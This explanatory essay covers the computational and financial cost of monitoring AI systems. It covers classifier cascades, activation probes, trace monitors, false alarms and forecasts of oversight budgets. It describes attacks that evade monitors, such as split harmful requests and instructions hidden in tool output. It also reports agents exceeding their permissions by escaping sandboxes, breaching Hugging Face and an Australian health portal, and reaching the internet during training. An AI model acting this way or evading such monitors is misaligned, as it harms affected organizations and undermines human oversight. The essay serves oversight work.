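Anthropic's best-known figures for the final system use different baselines. The 40-fold saving in computation is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of any design in the table. Relative to the separate classifiers, the saving is about 29-fold. The overhead of roughly 1% is a share of the computation that Claude Opus 4.0 itself uses. The original 23.7% was a share of the computation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which uses less, so the drop partly reflects the change of model. The month-long test that produced the 0.05% refusal rate ran on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the overhead was probably more than 1% because Sonnet 4.5 uses less computation than Opus 4.0.

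The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the drop is only about a third from the 0.073% rate of the separate classifiers in the table. The two designs between those classifiers and the final one refused slightly less than the final one.

The evidence that the final system is harder to defeat is weaker than the evidence that it costs less. At the rate found for the separate classifiers, testers would be expected to find about four serious weaknesses in 198,000 queries. They found one, but at that rate they would still find one or none about one time in nine by chance. The testers' questions and rewards also changed between some rounds. Still, the final system costs 3.5% as much as the old one, so it would be an improvement even if it were only equally hard to defeat.

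The probe alone did almost as well as Haiku 4.5 on attacks, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. These extra flags are acceptable when a flag only triggers a second check. Haiku clears about 99% of the exchanges that the probe escalates. If the system instead refused every exchange the probe flagged, it would turn away more than 5% of user requests.

False alarms from such filters can also interfere with evaluations. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that screened every prompt. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the system either refused a flagged prompt or passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A weaker model's answer annoys users less than a refusal, but several independent organizations reported that they couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because other models had answered some of their test prompts. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s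 Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic was working on filters with fewer false alarms.

### Combining a probe with a model that reads

Google DeepMind's cascade for detecting cyberattack requests accepts the probe's verdict when its score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues report that the cascade had a lower error rate than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. They also report that it outperformed both the probe and Gemini when it escalated 8% of cases. By the formula, escalating 8% of cases of average length would cost about a twelfth as much as running Gemini on every case, so the cascade that cost a fiftieth as much must have escalated fewer or shorter cases.

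Beyond a certain point, spending more to escalate additional cases raised the error rate. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every level of spending. These rankings are uncertain because most of the error bars overlap.

An upper threshold saves little compute when harmful requests are rare, because few exchanges score that high. It also leaves the probe's most confident false alarms without a second check. Anthropic's design avoids this by escalating everything above a single threshold, which takes slightly more compute.

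In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues tested cascades on a broader task. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognize conversations, such as requests for medical advice, in which the model's answer could lead to serious harm. They used artificial examples for training and six other datasets for testing, including medical records and conversations about mental health. The probes were about as accurate as text monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters but used around a million times less computation.

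Neither kind of monitor was good enough to use alone. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes cases, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best text monitor caught 55%. The probe caught many more at thresholds that wrongly flagged 20 to 40% of low-stakes cases, but an operator can tolerate that many false alarms only if a flag leads to another check.

McKenzie and colleagues' cascade sent the cases with probe scores closest to the median to a text monitor, then averaged the two monitors' scores. With the probe's help, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters did as well by reviewing 40% of the cases as it did alone by reviewing all of them. In general, the cascade matched a text monitor's accuracy with a third to a half of the computation. Adding a text monitor less accurate than the probe still improved the result, which suggests that the two make different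 mistakes. The cascade didn't beat the most accurate text monitor, Llama 3.3 70B, but it came close with a fraction of the computation.

These savings are much smaller than Anthropic's, where the second stage processes only one exchange in 18. One likely reason is that half of the test cases were high-stakes, whereas a probe can dismiss most real traffic as harmless. The median rule would work poorly for an operator looking for rare misuse. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, the exchanges closest to the median are ordinary, and the rule would escalate those instead of the most suspicious.

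Single words sometimes skewed the probe's scores. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". A text monitor in the second stage can correct that kind of mistake. In another case, humor lowered the score of a high-stakes request. The text monitor can correct that mistake only if the score is still high enough for the probe to escalate the request.

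### How much of a trace to read, and how often

A monitor that reads more of an agent's trace costs more but doesn't always catch more. Pramod and colleagues compared 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 artificial traces. The table shows three that use Gemma 4 26B, with thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless traces. The token counts are for a hypothetical trace of 30 messages of 500 tokens each, in which the agent writes every second message.

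| What the monitor reads and judges | Input tokens | Harmful requests in innocent-looking parts: caught | Instructions hidden in tool output: caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, each time the agent writes | 7,500 | 78% | 82% |
| The whole trace after every message, judging the intent of the conversation | 232,500 | 96% | no usable threshold |
| The whole trace each time the agent writes, judging the agent's latest action | 120,000 | 94% | 99.7% |

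The configuration that reads the most text was useless against hidden instructions. Even at its strictest threshold, it flagged 63% of the harmless traces, because the hidden instruction triggered it even when the agent had ignored that instruction. Asking about the agent's action instead fixed this and halved the amount of text it read.

The cheapest configuration could screen every trace and escalate the suspicious ones to the configuration that judges the agent's action. If it escalated 10% of traces, the two together would read about 19,500 tokens per trace, a sixth of what the second would read if it screened every trace alone. But they would miss about a fifth of the attacks, because the first catches only 78 to 82%.

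A smaller model misses more attacks. When a Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters judged the agent's actions, it caught 78% of the harmful requests split into innocent-looking parts but only 46% of the hidden instructions. The version with 27 billion parameters caught 95% of the split requests and 99.8% of the hidden instructions, using about 13 times the computation per token. GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI chose for its Codex reviewer, caught 96% and 97%, respectively.

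Having a monitor reason at length was a poor use of money. On requests split into innocent-looking parts, step-by-step reasoning made Gemma's output 49 to 80 times as long and raised its AUROC by only 0.013 to 0.036. It made Qwen3.6 27B's output 38 to 113 times as long and the monitor slightly less accurate with all four prompts tested.

Monitors often flagged harmful traces too soon. When a harmful request was split into innocent-looking parts, even the best configuration first flagged only half of the traces between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attack. Most of the other flags came earlier, often while the agent was still preparing, for example by drafting a deceptive email. Most monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28 to 48% of traces in which the agent later refused. In a cascade, such flags lead to an extra reading, but a monitor that blocked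 the agent at once would interrupt work that had done no harm.

A false alarm rate of 10% would be far too high for a monitor that acts alone, because it would produce a million flags a day in the chat service. When Pramod and colleagues lowered the false alarm limit to 2%, Gemma's three main configurations had no usable threshold in five of six combinations of monitor and attack.

### When almost every flag is false

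Even a very low false alarm rate produces mostly false flags when harmful exchanges are rare:

share of flags that are real = harmful exchanges caught ÷ (harmful exchanges caught + false alarms)

Suppose again that 100 of the 10 million daily exchanges are harmful, and that the monitor flags 5,000, the same 0.05% rate as Anthropic's final system. Even if it catches all 100 harmful exchanges, the other 4,900 flags are false alarms, so only 2% of its flags are correct. This is true even though it wrongly flags fewer than one in 2,000 harmless exchanges. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than 100 exchanges a day.

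This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because they contain so many harmful cases. If half of the test cases were harmful, more than 99.9% of the same monitor's flags would be correct. Pramod and colleagues therefore report how many attacks a monitor catches at a fixed false alarm rate, instead of using measures that depend on the share of harmful cases.

The operator can remove many false alarms by having a flagship model check each flag. At 2,000 tokens read and a 200-token verdict written, the check would cost 2.4 cents per exchange, or $240,000 a day for all the traffic but only $120 for the 5,000 flags. If the model confirms 95% of the real flags and 2% of the false ones, the operator loses five real cases and is left with 95 real flags and 98 false ones. The share of real flags rises from 2% to 49%, and at $1 per alert, the cost of human review falls from $5,000 to $193 a day.

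Cheaper second opinions also let the operator lower the threshold for flagging in the earlier stages. If the flagship's price fell tenfold, the same $120 would pay to check 50,000 flags a day instead of 5,000. Some of the extra 45,000 would be harmful exchanges the monitor would otherwise have missed.

The benefit depends on whether the second monitor makes different mistakes from the first. The false alarms are the harmless exchanges that look most dangerous, such as a student's question about toxic chemicals. A similar model might flag many of them again. If the second monitor confirmed half of the false alarms instead of 2%, fewer than 4% of the remaining flags would be real.

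Probes are useful here because they work differently from text monitors. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted attacks, a probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's score with a small text classifier's also blocked more attacks than averaging the scores of two text classifiers, and it cost less. Pramod and colleagues cite a similar result for text monitors, in which combining three different monitors brought 2.4 times the improvement of using three copies of one. An operator who can afford to run three monitors on each flagged case should therefore probably use three different ones.

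## Forecasting the cost of oversight

A monitor's future bill depends on how much text the target model handles, what share of it the monitor reads, and how far the price of a good enough monitor falls. If the monitor uses as many tokens per exchange as before, the forecast is a single line:

future bill = today's bill × growth in volume × change in coverage ÷ fall in price

The monitor in the chat example costs $2,800 a day and already reads every exchange, so its coverage stays the same. Suppose traffic grows fivefold a year. After two years it would be 25 times as large, and monitoring it at today's prices would cost $70,000 a day. If prices fell 13-fold a year, Epoch AI's average for a given level of ability, they would fall 169-fold over the two years, and the daily bill would be $414. The table gives the daily bill after two years for slower price declines and for traffic that grows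 tenfold a year.

| Yearly fall in the monitor's price | Traffic grows 5-fold a year | Traffic grows 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | $414 | $1,660 |
| 4.7-fold | $3,170 | $12,700 |
| 3-fold | $7,780 | $31,100 |
| 1.9-fold | $19,400 | $77,600 |
| None | $70,000 | $280,000 |

The bill falls only if the price of computation falls faster than traffic grows, and extra coverage raises the bill just as extra traffic does. An operator who reads a random tenth of the exchanges pays $280 a day now. Moving to full coverage over the two years, with fivefold traffic growth and a 4.7-fold price decline, would raise the bill to $3,170 a day. The cheaper computation would roughly cancel the growth in traffic, but not the tenfold increase in coverage.

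### Choosing a rate of decline

The average price decline of 13-fold a year is probably too fast for this monitor, because small models can already do its job and the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year once models have had an ability for two years. The threefold rate is roughly the part of the decline that researchers attribute to better algorithms, so it suits an operator who doesn't want to rely on cheaper chips or thinner profit margins.

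Even a forecast that costs will fall threefold a year may be too optimistic for an operator who pays list prices. Du estimates that token prices in the cheapest class of models halve every 1.1 years, a 1.9-fold fall each year. Prices probably fall more slowly because sellers use much of the efficiency gain to offer a better model at a similar price. An operator who doesn't need the extra ability could run a small open model on rented chips and switch to a smaller one whenever one passes the same tests.

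### When the monitor has to keep pace

A monitor of fixed ability is enough if its target, such as a request for a known poison, stays equally easy to recognize. It may not be enough for agents, which can get better at hiding what they do. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks improving monitors in proportion to the models they watch can help developers catch specific misconduct, such as escaping from a sandbox or tampering with an evaluation. He also acknowledges that stronger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less for a text monitor to check.

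An operator who follows this advice replaces the monitor each time a new generation of models comes out. If each new small model costs about as much as the last, the price in the formula doesn't fall, and the chat monitor's bill grows to $70,000 a day.

Overhead can stay constant while the bill grows. With price again as a proxy for computation, it is:

overhead = (monitor tokens × monitor price) ÷ (target tokens × target price)

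If both prices fall by the same factor f, the factor cancels:

(monitor tokens × monitor price ÷ f) ÷ (target tokens × target price ÷ f) = the same overhead

Traffic growth also cancels out of the overhead, because the monitor and the target both process more text. In the chat example with a flagship target, the monitor costs $2,800 a day and the target $320,000, an overhead of 0.9%. If traffic grew fivefold each year and both prices fell 4.7-fold each year, after two years they would cost $3,170 and $362,000 a day, and the overhead would still be 0.9%. A lower price per token therefore doesn't by itself reduce the share of computation that goes to oversight.

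Overhead changes if the monitor's price and the target's price fall at different rates, or if the monitor reads more text per target token. Suppose the service always moves to the newest flagship and flagship prices stay flat. After two years, the target would cost $8 million a day, and a monitor of fixed ability, at $3,170 a day, would add only 0.04%. But if the new flagship's misconduct were too subtle for small models to detect, and the operator needed a mid-sized monitor at the price of GPT-6 Sol, the overhead would be 19%.

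In theory, a monitor on a fixed budget can catch up with the best models. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares the best available model with the best one a buyer can run at a fixed price per token. It assumes that the computation used to train the largest models grows fivefold a year. Under the standard training recipe, model size grows with the square root of that computation, so the largest models grow about 2.2-fold a year. If the price falls ninefold a year, the buyer can run a model nine times as large each year for the same money. Better training algorithms help both sides equally. The paper's equations imply that the buyer gains on the frontier whenever the price falls faster than 2.2-fold a year, and can eventually afford the largest model.

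They also found some evidence of this in test scores. On MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge exam, the gap between the best model overall and the best one priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had narrowed sharply. However, their argument is about predicting human text, and they are unsure whether it applies to models that learn from their own attempts at problems. They also treat adversarial settings as a possible exception, and monitoring is adversarial. A monitor nearly as capable as its target on average could still miss the one trick the target has learned.

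### When every new model needs a test

An evaluator has to pay for the newest model, so the forecast needs different inputs:

future evaluation bill = today's bill × growth in the number of runs × growth in tokens per run × change in the newest model's price per token

Running AISI's 71 hacking tasks five times each costs about $3,550 per model. If the hardest tasks keep getting longer at the pace AISI measured, tokens per task will grow between 3.5- and 6-fold a year. If flagship token prices stay flat, the same number of runs would cost between $43,000 and $128,000 in two years. If better serving halved those prices each year, the cost would still rise to between $11,000 and $32,000. The total cost also scales with the number of models that need testing, which grows if developers release models more often.

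### How fast the volume is growing

Tenfold traffic growth is a realistic assumption for AI use as a whole. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites Google's figure of 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products and an outside estimate of about 5 billion for all providers. Both had been growing around tenfold a year.

Agents account for much of the growth. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, sorts its traffic into agents, people and a mixed group. Agents overtook people on February 6, 2026. Since then, agents' token use has grown 14-fold and people's 2.8-fold, according to Inc. Russia. The figures cover only one service, and the growth was interrupted by dips in April and July.

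Raw token counts can overstate how much text a monitor has to read. More than 85% of the agents' tokens on OpenRouter were cached text, which explains nearly all of the relative growth. A monitor that reads each message once processes only the new text. Epoch reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Reading all of them at $0.10 per million would cost $6 million, but if 85% were repeats, reading the rest once would cost $900,000, or about $11 per employee. An operator should therefore forecast new and repeated tokens separately.

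Use inside AI companies may grow much faster than use by customers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently been doubling about every month. Six months at that pace would bring a 64-fold increase. That pace can't last long, but while it does, a developer that monitors its own agents could exhaust a yearly monitoring budget within a few months.

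The number of chips limits how far this can go. Li found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, and *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. Epoch expects slower growth from here. The chips sold in that quarter added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, and total capacity can't keep growing 4.6-fold a year if the additions grow only 3.3-fold. The raw computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown even more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

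If token use grows tenfold a year and capacity grows 3.3- to 4.6-fold, smaller models and better software must provide the remaining two- to threefold gain each year to keep prices from rising. Researchers attribute a gain of about threefold a year to algorithms, which leaves little margin. Longer inputs also reduce the number of tokens that chips can generate. Epoch estimated that Nvidia's newest chips in use at the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens a second with a large open model if each request had 8,000 input tokens, but only 500 million if each had 128,000. These estimates treat each request as new, so caching would reduce the difference.

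In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents upcoming AI chips could run. They started from expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the chip, for 2025 through 2027, because its supply limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They converted these shipments into a number of GB300 chips and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can serve at once. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports a result of 30 to 170 million agents on leading models, or almost 2 billion on a cheap one. Running day and night, the agents on leading models would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees.

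These are estimates of how many agents the hardware could support, and nobody knows whether customers will want that many. But we can use them to estimate overhead without using prices. The same chips could run 30 to 60 million agents on Claude Fable 5 or 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a DeepSeek agent uses 1.6 to 3.2% as much capacity as a Fable 5 agent. That would be the overhead of monitoring a Fable 5 agent with DeepSeek V4 Pro if the monitor had the same workload as the agent.

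Spending is growing more slowly than token use. Li and Bye estimate that leading developers' revenue has recently grown fivefold a year, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computation is growing fourfold a year. If revenue grows fivefold while token use grows tenfold, the average price of a token halves each year. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different groups of companies, but it suggests that customers spend much of the savings from falling prices on better models. If the target's price halves each year while the price of a fixed monitor falls 4.7-fold, a 0.9% monitoring overhead drops to about 0.16% in two years.

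Some businesses already have far higher oversight overheads. Eric Syphard of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton says in IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* that several customers spent more on agents that monitor other agents and on storing the records than on building the original application. Many of these monitoring agents check for wasteful loops and other faults as well as dangerous behavior.

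### How earlier forecasts turned out

Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold per year up to December 2024. Two more years at that pace would have cut the price from $0.12 to $0.000075 per million tokens. In Erdil's cost model, running even a one-billion-parameter model on a rented H100 costs about $0.0016 per million tokens, 21 times as much. Newer chips are cheaper per operation, but the trend has still very probably not held.

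Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson took their ninefold yearly decline from the bottom of Epoch's range and called it conservative. Later estimates were 5- to 10-fold and 13-fold, which puts ninefold near the middle. If someone budgeted for a ninefold yearly decline and got a fivefold one, their bill after two years would be more than three times what they expected.

In May 2026, Epoch forecast that a shortage of computation would raise the price of tokens from large models and that everyday users would move to smaller ones. Six months later, the results are mixed. The output price of OpenAI's flagship model rose from $30 per million tokens for GPT-5.5 to $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra. But data from Ramp, an expense-management company, show that businesses' spending on AI slowed while their token use kept growing. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian attributes this mainly to competition among the leading developers,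 and says customers are still buying the best models because those have become so much cheaper. Epoch's forecast was about models of a fixed size, but developers keep the size of their flagships secret, so outsiders can't score it properly.

### What could slow the decline

The memory shortage is the most immediate risk. The memory chip maker Micron expects it to worsen in 2027 and 2028 and its customers to pay more than in 2026, according to Inc. Russia. Monitors that follow long traces are especially exposed because their large key-value caches need more memory. If the 4.7-fold decline includes a 1.4-fold yearly gain from cheaper hardware, and that gain stopped for two years, the chat monitor's bill would be 1.4^2 times as high, or about $6,200 a day instead of $3,170.

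Over longer periods, hardware has improved steadily. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. That is a gain of about 1.5 times a year over nine years. If algorithms stopped improving and chips kept that pace, the chat monitor's bill would rise to $31,100 in two years.

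Limited power could delay the price drops expected from new chips, because a data center can't run them without enough electricity. Li and Bye warn that construction and other obstacles could also delay the use of the chips they count. Where power is scarce, operators will favor the customers who pay most per megawatt, which could leave less computing capacity for monitoring that earns no revenue.

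Competition can lower prices only until the profit margin is gone. Epoch guessed in May 2026 that OpenAI's models had a gross margin of 50% and that Kimi K2.6, an open model, sold at close to cost. Eliminating a 50% margin halves the price once. If that happened over two years, prices would fall by an extra factor of about 1.4 per year during that period. If some sellers left the market and the others raised their margins, prices could rise even as costs fell. Operators who can switch models have some protection, and according to Ramp's data, more businesses move between providers than ever before.

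### What faster AI research could change

AI systems now help design their successors, which could make the cost of models fall much faster. The clearest public sign of faster progress is in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, where a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the log-perplexity of the company's models, a measure of how badly they predict unseen text from its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics.

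*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to these data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to that range would take about five or six months at the new rate, or roughly three to four years at the old one.

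The cause of the change is in dispute. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computation and less to automation, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the line is steep partly because of a one-time catch-up. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. A change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have caused such an artifact, but that change came in 2024, so it wouldn't explain a break in 2026.

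The measure also leaves out important progress because pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In his comparison, reported by IT之家, GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5 on an index that combines many benchmarks.

Evidence from another company points to faster progress overall. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses the company's internal data, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its central estimate, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's help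 with research probably accounts for most of the increase.

None of these measures includes the cost of running a model. If a lower loss comes from a larger model, each token costs more, but if it comes from better training at the same size, a smaller model can do the same monitoring and the price of a fixed ability falls faster. If AI-assisted research doubled the logarithmic rate of that price decline, from 4.7-fold to 22-fold a year, the chat monitor's bill after two years would be $143 instead of $3,170.

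Target models would improve faster too. A monitor that has to keep pace with them would need replacing more often, and its overhead would stay the same if the prices of the monitor and the target model fell at the same rate. Evaluators would have to test more new models each year, with less time for each. Pachocki thinks a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, and doubts that alignment and monitoring will progress fast enough to make it acceptable to proceed at full speed. He proposes that developers agree on limits they won't cross until their ability to monitor AI reaches a specific milestone.

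### Stating a forecast that can be checked

A useful forecast holds the monitor to a fixed performance standard. For the chat service, the standard might be to catch at least 90% of the cases in a secret test set while wrongly flagging no more than 0.1% of harmless exchanges. Without such a standard, an operator could meet any budget by switching to a monitor that catches less. If the monitor must remain effective as the agents it monitors change, it needs a separate forecast based on traces from the newest agents.

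The forecast should also give a range. Suppose the operator is 90% sure that traffic will grow between 3- and 10-fold a year, and 90% sure that the price will fall between 3- and 13-fold. Combining the extremes gives a daily bill of anywhere from $149 to $31,100 after two years. Both extremes are unlikely to occur together. If the two errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the widths of the ranges combine like the sides of a right triangle:

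width of the combined yearly range = √( ln(10 ÷ 3)² + ln(13 ÷ 3)² ) ≈ 1.9

Over two years the width doubles to 3.8, so the top of the range is about 44 times the bottom. The middle estimate is $2,150 a day, and the 90% range runs from about $320 to $14,400. The errors probably aren't independent, because cheaper tokens encourage people to use more of them. Fast growth in traffic would tend to come with fast declines in price, which would narrow the range somewhat.

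Human review needs its own line in the budget, since cheaper tokens don't lower reviewers' wages. At a false alarm rate of 0.1% and $1 per alert, the chat service now pays $10,000 a day for review. With 25 times the traffic, it would pay $250,000, far more than the computation costs in any of the fivefold scenarios. To keep the review bill at $10,000 a day with that traffic, the operator would have to cut the false alarm rate to 0.004%.

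The operator should set a date to compare the forecast with the results. A two-year forecast made in December 2026 could first be checked in December 2027. Assuming traffic grows fivefold by then, the daily computing bill should be about $1,080 if prices fall 13-fold a year, $2,980 if they fall 4.7-fold and $4,670 if they fall threefold. The operator should record traffic, coverage and price separately, because an error in one can offset an error in another. For example, tenfold traffic growth with a 9.4-fold price decline produces the same bill as fivefold growth with a 4.7-fold decline, but the operator would need a different plan for each.

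Outsiders can't check a developer's overhead today unless the developer publishes it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company log all its chip time by type of work and publish a summary. Monitoring is one of the types in their example. They argue that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. That error could still exceed the entire share of computation a company spends on monitoring, so the logs would reveal large changes in overhead more reliably than small ones.

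## Which oversight tasks become affordable and which do not

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) write in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that companies are deploying agents faster than anyone is building the means to monitor them. They note that logs cost money to keep and contain private data, and that several companies may each hold part of one agent's record. They add that real-time checks need computation and people to review the alerts. Falling prices help mainly with the computation.

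Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's finding that its classifiers could raise inference costs by over 20%, and add that Anthropic has since cut this to about 1%. The 1% figure is for a narrow task, blocking help with weapons in conversations. OpenAI monitors its own agents for many kinds of misconduct, including data theft and attempts to bypass safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's August 2026 estimate that this monitoring added 20% to the computation being monitored. The objection that monitoring takes too much computation therefore still partly holds for agents.

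The table gives the cost of six oversight tasks, calculated from prices alone. The small model is the monitor from the chat example, and the flagship's prices come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Cached text costs a twentieth of the input price for both models. The chat service has 10 million exchanges and 5,000 flags a day, and 193 of those flags remain after a flagship model checks them. The agent trace has 300 messages of 500 tokens, half of them written by the agent, and an investigation takes as much work as producing one such trace. The hacking runs cost $10 each, the average in AISI's tests.

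| Task | Small model | Flagship |
|---|---|---|
| Read every chat exchange, per day | $2,800 | $240,000 |
| Check one agent trace at ten points | 2 cents | $1.55 |
| Search a year of stored chats once | $1 million | $88 million |
| Give each of 5,000 flags five verdicts, per day | $3 | $300 |
| Investigate 193 flags in depth, per day | $18 | $1,560 |
| Repeat 355 hacking runs at 50 points in a flagship's training | not possible | $177,500 |

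### Every output and the whole trace

Having a small model read every chat exchange already costs less than 1% as much as running the flagship model being monitored. Using a flagship as the reader would cost 75% as much. That share would fall to 1% if a model that reads as well as today's flagship cost about 11 cents per million input tokens. If prices for a given ability keep falling between 4.7- and 13-fold a year, that will take roughly two to three years.

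OpenAI already monitors nearly everything its own agents do, using a system described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the system covers every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and setting with tools. OpenAI also monitors all internal use of Codex. An earlier monitor for its internal coding agents, described in AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*, missed less than 0.1% of their activity. IT Brief UK reports that the missed activity came mainly from custom or local set-ups, so cheaper tokens wouldn't have closed the gap.

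Random samples are still useful for checking a cascade. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* explains that OpenAI uses probes as the first stage and also sends the next stage a random 5% of the activity the probes do not flag. It does this because it is still learning whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct. In the chat example, where a probe escalates 5.5% of exchanges, such a sample would raise the second stage's daily bill from $154 to $286. If the probe missed ten harmful exchanges a day, the sample would include one about every two days.

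Long agent traces cost more to read, but caching makes frequent checks cheap. Having a flagship model read the 300-message trace once, at the end, costs $1.20 in input tokens. Having it check after every 30 messages costs $1.47, if the cached text is still available each time. OpenAI checks its internal Codex agents at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarizes its earlier work to free up context. It is moving toward checks at least every 30 minutes.

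Producing the trace costs the agent about $8. Having a flagship model check it ten times adds 19% to that cost, close to OpenAI's estimate for its own system. The match may be a coincidence, but NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI monitors its most important training runs and its internal Codex traffic with a model that reads the text, without using probes first, so probes can't save anything there. A text monitor at a tenth of the flagship's price would add 1.9%, and the small model would add 0.2%. A bank that uses a closed model can't attach probes, but it could still monitor the model very cheaply if a small text monitor were accurate enough.

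### Going back through old traces

When an operator discovers a new kind of failure, it can search stored traces for earlier cases, as OpenAI did in summer 2026. On June 18, an agent looking for information about public spending on medicines gained unauthorized access to an Australian health services portal. OpenAI found the incident on August 11 while reviewing its models' past activity, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. OpenAI has since notified dozens of organizations about agents that got past security controls or otherwise affected their systems, and it expects the review to take months.

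A year of the chat service's traffic comes to 7.3 trillion tokens. Searching it once with a small model costs $1 million, so the operator might do this once or twice a year and combine several questions in each search. If the price fell 4.7-fold, a search would cost about $220,000, and the operator could run one every month or two for the same yearly budget. Reading all the traffic with a flagship model would still be too expensive, but the operator could use one to check the most suspicious 1% for another $880,000.

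Probes are much less useful for old text, because the operator would have to either store the activations or run the target model on all the text again. Activations for a single layer of a large model take up about 10 kilobytes per token, or 73 petabytes for the year. Running the model again would cost $58 million at flagship prices.

A search also requires knowing what to look for. OpenAI has tried to find failures that nobody anticipated by having reasoning models read real conversations and check users' reactions for signs that the model they were talking to had failed them. This could work when the user notices something, even unconsciously, but there is no reaction to find when an agent misuses a password overnight.

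Developers can also test new monitors on old traces. OpenAI replayed the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach. But OpenAI already knew about the incident when it expanded the system. A better test came in September, when the monitors took 15 minutes to catch a model that had reached the internet during training, but a later review found other cases of outside access that the system hadn't rated as severe enough.

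### Are cheap monitors accurate enough?

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as monitors, most of which cost less than $10 per million output tokens. It pairs each of 1,505 examples of misconduct with a harmless response to the same task. The misconduct falls into three groups: unsafe content or code, sycophancy (giving a wrong answer because the user hinted at it) and specification gaming (exploiting a loophole to appear successful).

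Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models with lower miss rates tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). The table shows four models with two prompts, one asking only for a verdict and the other also asking the monitor to quote its evidence.

| Monitor | Missed, verdict only | False alarms, verdict only | Missed, with evidence | False alarms, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
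| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |

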